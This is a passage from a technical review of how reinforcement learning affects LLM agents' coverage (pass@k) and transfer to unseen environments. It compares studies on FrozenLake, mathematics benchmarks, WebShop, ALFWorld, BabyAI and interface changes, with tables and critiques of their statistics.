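| 2 | 76 | 80 |
| 5 | 77 | 81 |

The GRPO model had the same four-question lead with a single search. Both models also solved most of the bridge questions with one search, perhaps because the first paragraph already contained the answer or the model could guess the rest.

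In another test, Zhai and colleagues took the searches from each model's successful attempts and had both models write final answers from them. Accuracy was between 13.0% and 14.8% in all four combinations. The combinations differed by one or two answers, too few to show whether the gain came from better searching or better reasoning.

Extra turns can also hurt performance. Zhai and colleagues prove that pass@(k,T) can't fall as T grows, but they assume that an agent ignores turns it doesn't need. On comparison questions, their base model's pass@1 fell from 31.6% with two searches to 18.6% with five. Sampling noise can't explain the drop, because each figure is based on thousands of attempts. Agents evidently behave differently when they have turns to spare, so researchers have to measure performance at each turn limit separately, as this study did.

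### What "cannot solve" means

Zhai and colleagues define an agent's capability boundary as the set of problems it would solve at least once given unlimited attempts. They say RL expands capability if it adds a problem to this set.

Training can almost never give a model a new ability in the literal sense of making it able to solve a problem it had no chance of solving before. An LLM computes the probability of each next token with the softmax function, which gives every token in the vocabulary a probability above zero, so every answer the model could write has some chance of appearing. With unlimited attempts, even a useless model would solve every problem. Yue and colleagues acknowledge this, noting that tokens picked uniformly at random would eventually produce a correct solution.

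Many evaluations make some answers impossible by discarding the least likely tokens. Zhu and colleagues, for example, sample only from the most likely tokens that together have 90% of the probability. But the boundary between possible and impossible answers then depends on the evaluator's cutoff, and a stricter cutoff can rule out a solution even if the model hasn't changed.

Whether fine-tuning gives a model new abilities is a meaningful question only for a stated number of attempts. If a model fails 64 times out of 64, its true success rate could still be as high as 4.6% (the upper limit at 95% confidence). After 1,024 failures, the limit is 0.29%. Zhai and colleagues write that the base agent could not solve certain problems however many attempts it was given, but their data support only the much weaker claim that it probably solves them less than once in about 20 attempts.

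### FrozenLake, where coverage fell and rose

Findings about agents conflict most sharply on FrozenLake, the ice-crossing puzzle. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (not the team behind the 2025 AppWorld study) reported in *Why Do LLM Agents Fail in Exploring New Environments?* (October 2025) that RL lowered pass@8 on the puzzle for all four models they trained. Zhu and colleagues found the opposite with two larger models.

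| Study and model | Algorithm | Pass@8 before | Pass@8 after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct | PPO | 32.8 | 30.1 |
| Chen and colleagues, LLaMA3.2-1B-Instruct | PPO | 41.0 | 24.6 |
| Chen and colleagues, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | PPO | 49.2 | 30.7 |
| Chen and colleagues, Qwen2.5-3B | PPO | 26.9 | 16.0 |
| Zhu and colleagues, Qwen3-4B | PPO | 61.6 | 80.0 |
| Zhu and colleagues, Qwen3-8B | PPO | 58.5 | 85.0 |

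The 1.5-billion-parameter model's pass@1 rose from 17.2% to 22.1%, even though it solved fewer of the maps. Before training, it solved about half of them at least once in eight attempts, and roughly a third of its attempts at those maps succeeded. After training, it solved fewer than a third, but about 70% of its attempts at those maps succeeded.

Chen and colleagues call this exploration collapse and report it for Sokoban and Sudoku as well, but their detailed results are less uniform. On Sokoban, pass@8 fell sharply for one model, stayed level for another and rose for two. On Sudoku, three of the four models had a pass@8 of zero before training, so their scores could not fall. In WebShop and ALFWorld, pass@1 and pass@8 rose together.

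Their explanation is that the puzzles are unfamiliar to a language model. FrozenLake, for example, is presented as a grid of symbols. They measured unfamiliarity with perplexity, which is roughly the number of options the model is effectively choosing between at each token. FrozenLake grids had a perplexity of 187, although each cell can hold only one of six symbols. ALFWorld's prose descriptions had a perplexity of 6.

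Adding the coordinates of the player, the holes and the goal to each description lowered FrozenLake's perplexity to 15. But RL still reduced the 1.5-billion-parameter model's pass@8 from 51.2% to 34.8%, and it lowered the scores of two of the other three models. Unfamiliar notation can therefore be only part of the cause of the collapse.

A second remedy, called SPA, worked much better. The model first plays the game, describing the current state and predicting the next one before each move. A program then replaces these descriptions and predictions with the true states, and the model learns to imitate the corrected records before RL begins. On FrozenLake, pass@8 after SPA was between 46% and 75%, well above the base model in all four cases. When Chen and colleagues left the model's mistaken descriptions in the Sokoban records, SPA did worse than RL with coordinates alone. So the same RL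 algorithm that otherwise reduces coverage can increase it if the agent has first learned how its environment behaves. Each of these figures comes from a single training run.

The two studies differ in too many ways to isolate one cause, but the cause can't be the choice of algorithm, since both used PPO. Zhu and colleagues' models were newer and larger, and solved about 60% of the maps within eight attempts before any training. Their agents had up to 70 turns on ice that wasn't slippery. Chen and colleagues used slippery ice and capped responses at 400 tokens.

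Two of Chen and colleagues' models gained less than a point of pass@1 on FrozenLake, possibly because the ice is slippery and rewards therefore depend partly on luck. Training made their attempts less varied and taught them almost nothing. This resembles template collapse, in which an agent's reasoning stops depending on the board it is given, and which Wang and colleagues found in the same puzzles.

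Temperature probably contributes as well. Chen and colleagues sampled at 1.0 and Zhu and colleagues at 0.6. A lower temperature makes a model's attempts more alike, which would favor the trained model at large k, where the base model benefits from variety.

The length of training can also change the result. During RL on Sokoban, Chen and colleagues saw pass@k rise until about step 400, even at k = 1,024, and then decline until step 1,000. Results from only the first 400 steps would have suggested that RL broadens coverage.

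Zhu and colleagues' finding has the wider support of the two. Their GRPO-trained agents stayed ahead of the base models up to k = 128 in four environments, and the pattern held with GiGPO and PPO, with two models outside the Qwen3 series, and on Terminal-Bench's command-line tasks. Falling coverage seems to be a risk mainly for small models with little knowledge of the environment.

### A model that allows both outcomes

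Cheng and colleagues offer a theory in which RL can raise or lower coverage without creating any new strategy. They treat an answer as the result of two choices. Given a problem x, the model first picks a strategy z and then carries it out to produce an answer y:

π(z, y | x) = π(z | x) · π(y | x, z)

RL makes the strategies that work on the training problems more likely. Because the model represents related problems in related ways, this preference carries over to a new problem x′:

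π_RL(z | x′) ∝ π_base(z | x′) · Πᵢ [ π_RL(z | xᵢ) / π_base(z | xᵢ) ]^c(x′, xᵢ)

The product runs over the training problems xᵢ, and c(x′, xᵢ) measures how much the model's representation of the new problem overlaps with that of each training problem. If a strategy became three times as likely on one training problem and the overlap is 0.5, the strategy gains a factor of √3, or about 1.7, on the new problem. (The symbol ∝ means that the results still need rescaling to add up to 1.)

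After long training with a very weak KL penalty, the model puts all its probability on the strategies that work best on the training problems. The relative probabilities of these strategies stay the same as in the base model.

A hypothetical example shows how training can raise or lower success by changing how often a model uses strategies it already has. Suppose that on planning puzzles a base model writes down a plan immediately 90% of the time, works backward from the goal 8% of the time, and checks every move 2% of the time. Training reinforces only the last two, raising them to 80% and 20%. If a puzzle can be solved only by checking every move, and the model always does this correctly, success rises from 2% to 20% and pass@8 from 15% to 83%. If another puzzle can be solved only by writing down a plan immediately, success falls from 90% to zero.

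Cheng and colleagues also prove conditions under which either the base model or the trained model must have higher coverage. On a benchmark with 1,024 attempts per problem, the base model's coverage will be more than 10 points higher if training removes every working strategy for a fifth of the problems and the base model's success rate was 0.29% or less on at most a twentieth of all problems. The trained model's coverage will be more than 5 points higher if the base model succeeds on at most 0.024% of attempts at a fifth of the problems and training leaves at most a twentieth of all problems with success rates of 0.29% or less. Both results depend on whether success rates cross a threshold of roughly one divided by the number of attempts.

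### Coverage after training on mathematics

Cheng and colleagues looked for both outcomes in real models. They trained Qwen3-14B-Base and Gemma-3-12B-IT on 48,000 mathematics problems with GRPO, then sampled 1,024 answers to each test question. The test tasks are all single-turn, including BoxNet, where the model writes a complete plan for moving colored boxes to their targets. Each cell gives the score in percent before and after RL.

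| Benchmark | Qwen, pass@1 | Qwen, pass@1024 | Gemma, pass@1 | Gemma, pass@1024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 73.0 → 87.1 | 97.8 → 96.6 | 81.3 → 82.7 | 94.8 → 94.4 |
| AIME 2024 | 15.7 → 33.5 | 90.0 → 83.3 | 24.4 → 27.8 | 80.0 → 76.7 |
| AIME 2025 | 12.0 → 24.0 | 76.7 → 83.3 | 18.1 → 20.5 | 66.7 → 60.0 |
| BoxNet | 3.8 → 9.9 | 34.0 → 51.0 | 9.1 → 7.3 | 16.0 → 30.0 |

The changes on AIME, a mathematics competition, are smaller than they look because each year's test has only 30 questions. Qwen's coverage fell by two questions in one year and rose by two in the other. For three of these four questions, the change came from one to three correct answers out of 1,024.

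BoxNet is better evidence. Gemma kept all 16 of the puzzles it could already solve and added 14 others, a split that would occur by chance about once in 8,000 times. Its pass@1 still fell, because it lost 2,819 correct answers on the old puzzles and gained only 1,011 on the newly solved ones. One puzzle accounts for 749 of those 1,011. The base model had failed it on all 1,024 attempts. In an example that Cheng and colleagues print, the base model's plan delivered only the red box, while the trained model's plan delivered all three boxes. The other 13 newly solved puzzles account for the remaining 262 correct answers, an average success rate of about 2%.

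RL can also remove an ability completely. Cheng and colleagues trained another copy of Qwen on the same mathematics plus 5,000 coding problems. In one programming task, the program must sum the differences between all pairs in a list of up to 100,000 numbers. The base model solved it in 375 of 1,024 attempts, and at least one of its correct programs sorted the list first, which makes the sum quick to compute. The trained model never solved it, because every program it wrote was too slow. Across 377 programming tasks, the trained model gained the ability to solve 12 and lost the ability to solve 22, while its pass@1 rose from 19.7% to 31.6%.

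Cheng and colleagues used GPT-5.6 Luna to sort the Qwen models' solutions to 240 questions by their main idea. The mathematics-trained model used fewer different strategies than the base model, averaging 2.66 in 16 answers to a question compared with 3.24. However, 12.7% of its answers used a strategy that never appeared in the base model's 16 answers to the same question. On one programming question, all 16 of the base model's answers compared every pair of positions, while 11 of the trained model's answers used a faster binary search.

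This doesn't make those strategies new. If the base model uses a strategy 5% of the time, there is a 44% chance that none of 16 answers will use it. It would take far more answers to show that the base model hardly ever uses it.

The theory has a similar limitation. It assumes a fixed list of strategies, so it shows that reweighting could produce these results but can't test whether RL ever adds to the list. Cheng and colleagues also use it to interpret gains and losses they had already observed. A harder test would be to measure the overlaps between problems first, then use them to predict which test questions a model will gain or lose.

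### Why long tasks blur the distinction

Reweighting may have larger effects on agents than on models that answer in one turn, because small changes in per-step reliability compound over a long task. Suppose a task has ten steps and an agent has a 50% chance of completing each one. It then finishes the task in about 0.1% of attempts, and its pass@64 is 6%. If training raises the chance to 70% per step, it finishes in 2.8% of attempts, and its pass@64 is 84%. In a test with 64 attempts per task, the agent would appear to have gained a new ability, even though it has only become more reliable at steps it could already complete half the time.

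In Zhu and colleagues' experiments, the extra reliability came mainly from better error recovery, but such gains compound over many steps in the same way. This compounding also suggests how sharpening a model's existing abilities could expand its coverage. A short mathematics problem has fewer steps, so RL has less room to turn a modest gain in reliability into success on a task the base model almost never completes.

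The best measure for a developer depends on how people will use the agent. Using pass@k assumes that something, such as a set of unit tests, can recognize the successful attempt among k, and that failed attempts do no harm. Chen and colleagues' trained 1.5-billion-parameter FrozenLake agent solves 22% of the maps with one try, compared with 17% for the base model. The base model is better when the agent gets eight tries and there is a way to check them, solving 49% compared with the trained model's 31%.

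## Transfer to environments the agent has not seen

RL in one environment improves an agent's performance there much more than it changes performance in other environments, where the effect is hard to predict. The two most detailed studies disagree on whether performance elsewhere rises or falls. Xi and colleagues found that agents trained in one environment gained a little over three points on average in four others, while a team at Meta found that success in other environments usually fell.

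### Five training environments, four unseen ones each

Xi and colleagues trained ten Qwen2.5 agents in one environment each, then tested every agent in all five environments. The table shows how many points each agent gained or lost compared with its untrained model. The first number in each cell is for the 3-billion-parameter model and the second is for the 7-billion-parameter model. Parentheses mark the training environment.

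| Trained in | WebShop | SearchQA | TextCraft | ALFWorld | BabyAI | Mean of the four unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop | (+72.6 / +57.9) | +2.2 / +2.1 | +4.0 / +7.1 | +9.9 / −2.4 | +9.1 / +12.2 | +6.3 / +4.7 |
| SearchQA | +7.7 / +18.5 | (+18.1 / +14.9) | +8.3 / +1.6 | −1.1 / −9.8 | +3.9 / +13.3 | +4.7 / +5.9 |
| TextCraft | −0.8 / +9.7 | −1.5 / +1.0 | (+59.4 / +47.3) | −2.2 / +4.9 | +1.9 / +11.0 | −0.7 / +6.7 |
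| ALFWorld | +6.6 / +5.7 | −0.2 / −1.6 | +10.4 / +2.5 | (+78.6 / +65.4) | +2.9 / +5.9 | +4.9 / +3.1 |
| BabyAI | +13.1 / −18.3 | −1.0 / −1.8 | +2.3 / +5.6 | −8.7 / +1.6 | (+24.7 / +21.8) | +1.4 / −3.2 |

Positive transfer to unseen environments was common but usually small. Scores rose in 28 of the 40 unseen cases, with an average gain of 3.3 points for the smaller model and 3.4 for the larger one, compared with gains of 15 to 79 points in the training environments.

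Agents improved far more in some unseen environments than in others. All eight agents trained in other environments improved on BabyAI, which accounts for 62% of the larger model's total gain in unseen environments. All eight also improved on TextCraft. For both models, the average change was close to zero on SearchQA and slightly negative on ALFWorld.

By Xi and colleagues' own classification, TextCraft checks actions as strictly as ALFWorld and has the same all-or-nothing reward, and neither requires world knowledge. These similarities weaken the researchers' suggestion that BabyAI and TextCraft are easy to transfer to because they need little background knowledge, while ALFWorld and SearchQA are hard because they check actions strictly and give little feedback. A simpler explanation for SearchQA is that even agents trained on it gained only 15 to 18 points, so training elsewhere had little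 room to help.

The results also depend heavily on the model. Across the 20 combinations of training and test environment, the smaller model's changes barely correlate with the larger model's (−0.06). Leaving out the most extreme pair, BabyAI to WebShop, raises the correlation only to about 0.3. Using the smaller model's results to choose a training environment for the larger one would therefore be little better than guessing. Each row describes only one trained agent per model, so some of this scatter may be chance variation between training runs. The preprint's abstract called transfer to unseen environments "weaker". The conference version, *Does Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, calls it "unstable", which fits these numbers better.

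### From answering questions to shopping

The largest gain in an unseen environment came from training on SearchQA, which raised the 7-billion-parameter model's WebShop score from 28.6 to 47.1. In one example, the untrained model pastes the whole shopping request into the search box, gets many irrelevant products and picks one from the wrong category. The SearchQA-trained agent searches for the key details, finds the relevant information on a cluttered results page and chooses the right item.

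This apparently general search skill transferred mainly in one direction. Training on WebShop raised SearchQA scores by only about 2 points for either model. A good WebShop query only has to match a product listing, whereas the hard part of SearchQA is finding an obscure fact. Training without search also helped on WebShop, where the larger model gained 9.7 points after training on TextCraft.

Agents may not learn to refine their queries without search training. In another example from Xi and colleagues, two agents struggle at first with a SearchQA question. The agent trained on SearchQA recovers by making its queries more specific, while the one trained on ALFWorld keeps repeating nearly the same search and giving the same answer until it fails.

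Xi and colleagues also classified the agents' failures in unseen environments. On WebShop, contradictions or forgetting, such as repeating a finished step, were involved in 21.9% of failures by agents trained elsewhere, compared with 4.3% for agents trained there. On SearchQA, agents trained elsewhere guessed or made up an answer in 21.2% of their failures, a similar share to agents trained there. In every environment, over 10% of failures involved an agent that became confident too early and stopped checking. These percentages are shares of failures, so they don't measure how often agents make each mistake.

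### Why training on BabyAI hurt on WebShop

The 7-billion-parameter model trained on BabyAI has the worst average in the table:

(−18.3 − 1.8 + 5.6 + 1.6) / 4 = −3.2

The whole loss comes from WebShop, where the score fell from 28.6 to 10.3. The average over the other three environments is +1.8.

BabyAI lists the valid actions at every turn, and Xi and colleagues argue that the agent comes to depend on this list and so fails in environments that don't provide one. Such lists do make tasks easier. Liu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Action-Space Shaping for LLM Agents*, found that showing Qwen3-4B only the currently legal actions, instead of all actions, raised its success rate by 8.8 points. However, any such dependence does not occur in every model, because the 3-billion-parameter model trained with the same BabyAI list and its WebShop score rose by 13.1 points.

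Two Stanford students tested the explanation in a course project. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on BabyAI twice, once with the list at every turn and once with only a few fixed examples of the action format. Both training runs raised the BabyAI score from about 27 to 32 and left ALFWorld success unchanged at 1.3%. When the students removed the list from BabyAI at test time, the trained agents lost 4 to 5 points, while the untrained model lost 8.5. Adding a list to ALFWorld made no difference.

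This is coursework, with one training run per version, and it doesn't resolve the main puzzle. A success rate of 1.3% is one ALFWorld task out of 80, so the test could hardly have detected any harm from the list. The students also didn't test the larger model or WebShop, where the collapse occurred. Their results still make it less likely that agents trained with the list can't act without it.

### Changing only the interface

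Moving an agent from BabyAI to WebShop changes the tasks, observations and available actions all at once. Researchers can isolate the effect of the interface by keeping the tasks the same and changing only how the agent expresses its actions.

Gu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Agents Learn from Trajectory-SFT*, renamed the actions in 16 environments and kept a description of each action in the prompt. When the new names had meanings similar to the old ones, the WebShop score of AgentLM-14B, an agent trained by imitation, fell from 61.2 to 4.4. The score of GPT-3.5, which had no such training, rose from 46.0 to 56.4.

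In the ALFWorld tests, imitation training raised Qwen3-8B's success rate from 46% to 51% when the actions kept their original names. When the actions had new names, the trained model averaged 37% and the untrained model almost 50%. Testing only with the original names would have been misleading, because training made the model worse at the same household chores when the action names were unfamiliar.

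RL seems to create less of this dependence but doesn't remove it. In *One Task, Many Interfaces*, Tajdini, Kaur and Qi (2026) trained two small models with GRPO to call software tools. They then tested the models on tasks with changes the models had not practiced, such as spelling mistakes, misleading copies of tools, or a cheaper equivalent of the right tool under an unfamiliar name. The table shows accuracy in percent.

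| Training | Qwen2.5-3B, original | Qwen2.5-3B, changed | Qwen3.5-4B, original | Qwen3.5-4B, changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.7 | 33.9 | 84.2 | 73.9 |
| GRPO | 73.3 | 40.6 | 84.8 | 76.4 |
| GRPO with varied interfaces | 74.0 | 54.2 | 84.8 | 79.7 |
| The same, with a consistency penalty | 74.9 | 56.1 | 85.0 | 80.7 |

Ordinary GRPO raised accuracy on the changed tasks too, but the smaller model's accuracy gap between original and changed tasks grew from 29.8 to 32.7 points. The model had learned to pick tools with familiar names, and in some of the changed tasks the familiar name belonged to the worse tool.

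The last two methods replace tool names with neutral labels such as "function_01", so the model has to read the descriptions. During training, they also shuffle the tools and add inferior copies. The consistency penalty, which discourages the model from choosing differently when equivalent tools appear under different labels, adds only 1 to 2 points. Much of the smaller model's improvement comes from the neutral labels, which raise the ordinary GRPO model's accuracy on the changed tasks from 40.6% to 49.5% without further training.

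Most of these tests involve a single turn. On τ²-bench, a multi-turn customer-service benchmark, the Qwen3.5-4B agent trained with the consistency penalty performed more evenly across interfaces than the one trained with ordinary GRPO, but it scored lower, even under the changed interfaces.

Liu, Tan and colleagues changed the structure of the tools as well as their names. In one version, a single tool handled every operation. In another, the agent had to open a transaction, enter each argument in a separate call and then confirm. When they trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO on the original tools, success with those tools rose from 77% to 82%. It rose from 36% to 47% with the single tool and from 28% to 30% with the transaction tools. Training on a mixture of seven versions brought the three rates to 81%, 79% and 62%.

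They conclude that training fixes an agent's failures with an interface only if the training data include that interface, but one of their control experiments points to an exception. After training only on the transaction version, the agent also did better on a version where it had to look up a tool's arguments before using it, with success rising from 7% to 49%. This happened only when the training environment rejected invalid calls. When the environment instead inferred the intended call and ran it, success stayed at about 8%.

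The agent had probably learned to respond to rejected calls, which is useful with almost any interface. But the evidence is weak because the comparison uses one training run per condition, and two runs without a KL penalty averaged only 20%. On four existing benchmarks, the agent trained on all seven versions improved by an average of 3 points with interfaces like those in its training and by 0.3 points with others.

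### When success elsewhere falls

The Meta study is by Liu and colleagues (January 2026), a different team from Liu, Tan and colleagues. They used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which almost never succeeded on WebShop or SciWorld. Further training could hardly lower those scores, so they prepared two starting models that did better. They trained the first with 20 steps of RL on WebShop. They gave the second supervised training on expert demonstrations from SciWorld and on the first model's attempts at ALFWorld and WebShop.

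They then trained each starting model for 150 steps in one environment and tested it in the others. Each result is an average over the last four checkpoints of each of three training runs. The table shows success rates in percent, with the training environment in parentheses.

| Model | ALFWorld | WebShop | Sokoban | SciWorld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First starting model | 25.8 | 34.4 | 12.5 | 3.1 |
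| After RL on ALFWorld | (73.0) | 15.2 | 14.0 | not reported |
| After RL on WebShop | 10.8 | (58.0) | 12.8 | not reported |
| After RL on Sokoban | 20.5 | 15.0 | (48.5) | not reported |
| Second starting model | 21.9 | 38.3 | 14.1 | 18.0 |
| After RL on ALFWorld | (82.5) | 30.5 | 9.8 | 10.0 |
| After RL on WebShop | 17.0 | (67.0) | 9.0 | 13.8 |
| After RL on Sokoban | 20.0 | 34.0 | (49.8) | 13.0 |
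| After RL on SciWorld | 19.8 | 35.8 | 12.0 | (38.2) |

Success rates fell in 16 of the 18 cases outside the training environment. The largest drops were on WebShop, where the first model fell from 34.4% to about 15% after RL on ALFWorld or Sokoban. The exact sizes of the drops are uncertain because the paper's tables report different figures. For WebShop after RL on ALFWorld, one table lists 15.2% for the first model and 30.5% for the second, while another lists 10.8% and 17.8%.

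The smaller drops may be noise. Every starting score in the table equals a whole number of successes out of 128, which suggests each comes from a single test of 128 attempts. Such a score can easily be off by 3 or 4 points. Several comparisons also share each starting score, so if one was too high by chance, all the trained agents would look worse in that environment.

Much of the decline on WebShop is forgetting rather than failed transfer. The original Llama model scored nearly zero there, and the first starting model reached 34.4% through RL on WebShop. Further training on ALFWorld erased more than half of that gain, but the agent still scored higher than the original Llama.

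Forgetting doesn't explain every decline. Seven of the 18 results come from environments that weren't used to prepare the starting model. Success rates there fell by 4.3 points on average, with changes ranging from −15.0 to +1.5. The largest drop was in the first model's ALFWorld success rate, which fell from 25.8% to 10.8% after more training on WebShop. The model's earlier agent training hadn't included ALFWorld, so RL damaged an ability the model had without that training.

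### Why the two studies disagree

Two combinations of training and test environment appear in both studies. The table shows the change in points.

| Study and starting model | Trained on WebShop, tested on ALFWorld | Trained on ALFWorld, tested on WebShop |
|---|---|---|
| Xi and colleagues, Qwen2.5-3B | +9.9 | +6.6 |
| Xi and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B | −2.4 | +5.7 |
| Liu and colleagues, first model | −15.0 | −19.2 |
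| Liu and colleagues, second model | −4.9 | −7.8 |

Part of the difference comes from the starting models. Xi and colleagues began with models that had not been trained as agents on WebShop, so the models had no recently learned WebShop skill to lose.

The WebShop scores also use different metrics. Xi and colleagues report average rewards, while Liu and colleagues report success rates. Average reward can rise when the success rate does not, as it did for the 2022 WebShop agent.

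A difference in the prompts could matter more. Liu and colleagues' example prompts list the available actions at every turn in all four environments, while Xi and colleagues' agents get no such list in WebShop or ALFWorld. If part of what transfers is the habit of writing valid actions, it would help in Xi and colleagues' tests but make little difference in Liu and colleagues', where the prompt already lists those actions. The Meta results also show that agents can get worse in other environments even when the list is always present, so losing the list can't be the general cause of negative transfer.

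The studies also differ in turn limits and model families. Xi and colleagues allowed 20 turns in every test, whereas Liu and colleagues allowed 50 in ALFWorld and 15 in WebShop. No experiment has changed these factors one at a time, so it isn't clear how much each contributes.

### Which environments do the least damage

Liu and colleagues ranked the training environments by how well agents trained in each one did in the others. For each test environment, they ranked the agents trained in the other three, then added up each agent's ranks. They compared the totals with two properties of the training environments. "State richness" is the average number of characters in the text that describes a state. "Planning complexity" is the average number of turns the second starting model took per attempt, with every failed attempt counted as 50 turns.

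| Training environment | Characters per state | Turns per attempt | Sum of ranks (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SciWorld | 2,851 | 43.5 | 3 |
| Sokoban | 3,114 | 44.0 | 5 |
| WebShop | 3,063 | 33.9 | 6 |
| ALFWorld | 1,572 | 42.0 | 8 |

They conclude that agents keep more of their other abilities when they train in environments with rich states and complex planning. With four environments and two properties, one could find an explanation for almost any ranking. ALFWorld is rated "medium" in planning complexity and SciWorld "high", although they differ by only 1.5 turns. Failures also count as 50 turns, so the number of turns mostly reflects how often the starting model fails.

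The researchers ruled out one simple alternative explanation, that agents lose more elsewhere when they learn more in training. Training the Sokoban agents for 300 steps and the SciWorld agent for 240 roughly doubled their gains in the training environment, but lowered their scores in the other environments by only about one more point on average.

The realism of the training environment did not predict how well training transferred. Success on SciWorld fell from 18.0% to 13.0% after training on Sokoban, an abstract puzzle, and to 10.0% after training on ALFWorld, whose household tasks look much more like laboratory work.

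*EnterpriseBench Corecraft* (2026) describes an environment that simulates professional workflows. The paper says agents trained there generalize because the tasks are varied, experts wrote detailed scoring rules, and the environment is realistic. The environment combines all three features, so the result can't show that realism matters by itself.

The effect of complexity is easier to isolate when it varies within one environment, and *PhantomEnvironments* (2026) did this with questions about fictional worlds. Training on questions that require a chain of dependent lookups transferred to real-world questions at least as well overall as training on questions made harder in other ways. Adding questions that compare two things helped mainly on real questions of that type. Adding extra conditions backfired, because agents began pasting the whole question into the search box instead of breaking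 it into parts. Harder training tasks therefore help only if they push the agent toward a method that also works elsewhere.

### Adding distracting text

Liu and colleagues also tested state richness directly by adding irrelevant text to the observations during training. They added unrelated objects, such as a cracked bowl, to ALFWorld rooms, and advertisements and unsuitable products to WebShop pages. In Sokoban, they added descriptions of objects beyond the walls that the player could never reach. The goals, actions and rewards stayed the same.

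The table shows success rates for the first starting model. (The paper's percentage improvements for this model do not follow from its own formula, so the raw rates are a better guide.)

| Trained on | Tested on | Before training | After ordinary RL | After RL with distracting text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | WebShop | 34.4 | 15.2 | 23.8 |
| ALFWorld | Sokoban | 12.5 | 14.0 | 11.2 |
| WebShop | ALFWorld | 25.8 | 10.8 | 17.8 |
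| WebShop | Sokoban | 12.5 | 12.8 | 11.0 |
| Sokoban | ALFWorld | 25.8 | 20.5 | 21.2 |
| Sokoban | WebShop | 34.4 | 15.0 | 24.8 |

The distracting text recovered 7 to 10 points in three of the six cases and slightly lowered both Sokoban results. With the second starting model, it raised success in unseen environments by 2.3 points on average. The largest gain was on ALFWorld after training on WebShop, from 17.0% to 25.8%. Average success in the training environments hardly changed. But in 14 of the 15 cases across both models, the agent still did worse in unseen environments than before RL, so the added text reduces the loss but seldom produces positive transfer.

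Liu and colleagues take this as causal evidence that richer states help. However, the added text changed at random, so it made observations more varied as well as longer. Variety alone could stop an agent from memorizing the exact look of its training environment. Training with the same extra paragraph every time would separate the two explanations. Developers have to limit the added text, because too much makes the training tasks hard to learn.

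### Supervised warm-up and written reasoning

The supervised warm-up before RL also affected how much the two starting models forgot. After RL on Sokoban, WebShop success fell from 34.4% to 15.0% with the first model, but only from 38.3% to 34.0% with the second, whose warm-up had included WebShop. Similarly, after RL on WebShop, ALFWorld success fell by 15.0 points with the first model and 4.9 with the second.

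The warm-up data for these two environments came from the first starting model's attempts, including failed ones, so even imperfect practice in an environment may protect an agent's skill there during later training. The protection didn't extend to Sokoban, which the warm-up left out. After RL on ALFWorld or WebShop, the first model's Sokoban success stayed at 13% to 14%, while the second model's fell from 14.1% to between 9% and 10%. That fall is small compared with the uncertainty in the starting score, so the evidence for protection is stronger than the evidence for harm.

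Finally, Liu and colleagues turned off the written reasoning that agents produce before each action. This sometimes helped in the training environments. After training on Sokoban, the second model succeeded there 74.8% of the time without reasoning and 49.8% with it. In other environments, agents usually did worse without reasoning. After RL on ALFWorld, the second model solved 30.5% of WebShop tasks with reasoning and 1.0% without it. The main exception was Sokoban, where several agents trained elsewhere did slightly better without reasoning.

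Liu and colleagues suggest that writing out its reasoning keeps an agent from relying on shortcuts that work only in its training environment. Their experiment can't confirm this because they turned reasoning off during both training and testing. An agent may need to reason when it is tested in an unfamiliar shop, however it was trained. Testing the starting models without reasoning would show how much of the drop in performance comes from removing reasoning at test time.

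## Training on many environments

An agent trained in one environment can pick up habits that are useless elsewhere, such as relying on a list of valid actions. Training on many environments should discourage these habits, because a habit that works in only one environment doesn't increase reward in the others. But the model could also learn a separate set of habits for each environment, which would leave it no better prepared for a new one.

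In the most detailed controlled experiment, adding a second training environment barely improved agents' performance in environments they hadn't seen. Two larger studies trained models on hundreds of varied tasks and found gains on outside benchmarks. Neither study compared its models with ones trained on a narrower set of tasks, so the results don't show that variety caused the gains.

### A second environment

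Xi and colleagues started with their five 7-billion-parameter agents, each already trained in a different environment. They made four copies of each agent and trained one copy in each of the other four environments. This produced 20 agents, covering every pair of environments in both orders. For each environment, the table gives one average for the four agents trained in it first and another for the four trained in it second.

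| Environment | Untrained | Trained only here | Trained here first, then elsewhere | Trained elsewhere first, then here |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop | 28.6 | 86.5 | 85.9 | 82.8 |
| SearchQA | 31.2 | 46.1 | 45.2 | 42.0 |
| TextCraft | 33.6 | 80.9 | 75.0 | 80.8 |
| ALFWorld | 26.6 | 92.0 | 88.8 | 91.9 |
| BabyAI | 67.0 | 88.8 | 89.5 | 85.1 |

Training on a second environment lowered the agents' scores on the first by only 2 points on average. The WebShop agent, for example, scored 86.5 on WebShop before training on TextCraft and 86.3 after it. The largest losses were on TextCraft, where the score fell in all four cases and training on SearchQA lowered it from 80.9 to 71.6.

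Liu and colleagues at Meta found much more forgetting on WebShop. Their starting model had been trained with RL on WebShop for only 20 steps, whereas Xi and colleagues trained each agent until its performance leveled off. Models may retain a skill better after training on it more thoroughly, but the two studies also used different models and metrics.

Training in one environment first didn't generally help agents learn a second. Only five of the 20 two-stage agents did better than agents trained only in the second environment, and the average score was 2.3 points lower. The largest drop was on BabyAI after training on ALFWorld, where the agent scored 75.6 compared with 88.8 for direct training. Xi and colleagues nonetheless write that two-stage agents match or exceed directly trained ones, citing an agent trained first on WebShop that scored 82.5 on TextCraft, compared with 80.9 for direct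 training.

Agents trained in two environments in sequence scored an average of 3.8 points above the untrained model in the three environments they had never trained in, compared with 3.4 points for agents trained in one environment. The second environment therefore added almost nothing to transfer on average. Results varied widely, from a gain of 15 points after ALFWorld and then SearchQA to a loss of 5 points after ALFWorld and then WebShop.

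### BabyAI and the order of training

Training the 7-billion-parameter model in BabyAI lowered its WebShop score, and training in a second environment often failed to restore it. The six two-stage agents that trained in BabyAI but not WebShop averaged 2.2 points below the untrained model on WebShop, while the six that trained in neither environment averaged 17 points above it. Adding BabyAI after TextCraft lowered the WebShop score from 38.3 to 23.0.

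Training on SearchQA partly offset BabyAI's harm to WebShop scores. An agent trained on SearchQA before BabyAI still scored 44.4 on WebShop, and one trained on SearchQA afterwards recovered from 10.3 to 33.7. When an agent trained on WebShop before BabyAI, its WebShop score stayed at 86.4. BabyAI therefore doesn't erase what an agent has already learned from WebShop, but it does seem to make an agent that hasn't trained on WebShop worse at it.

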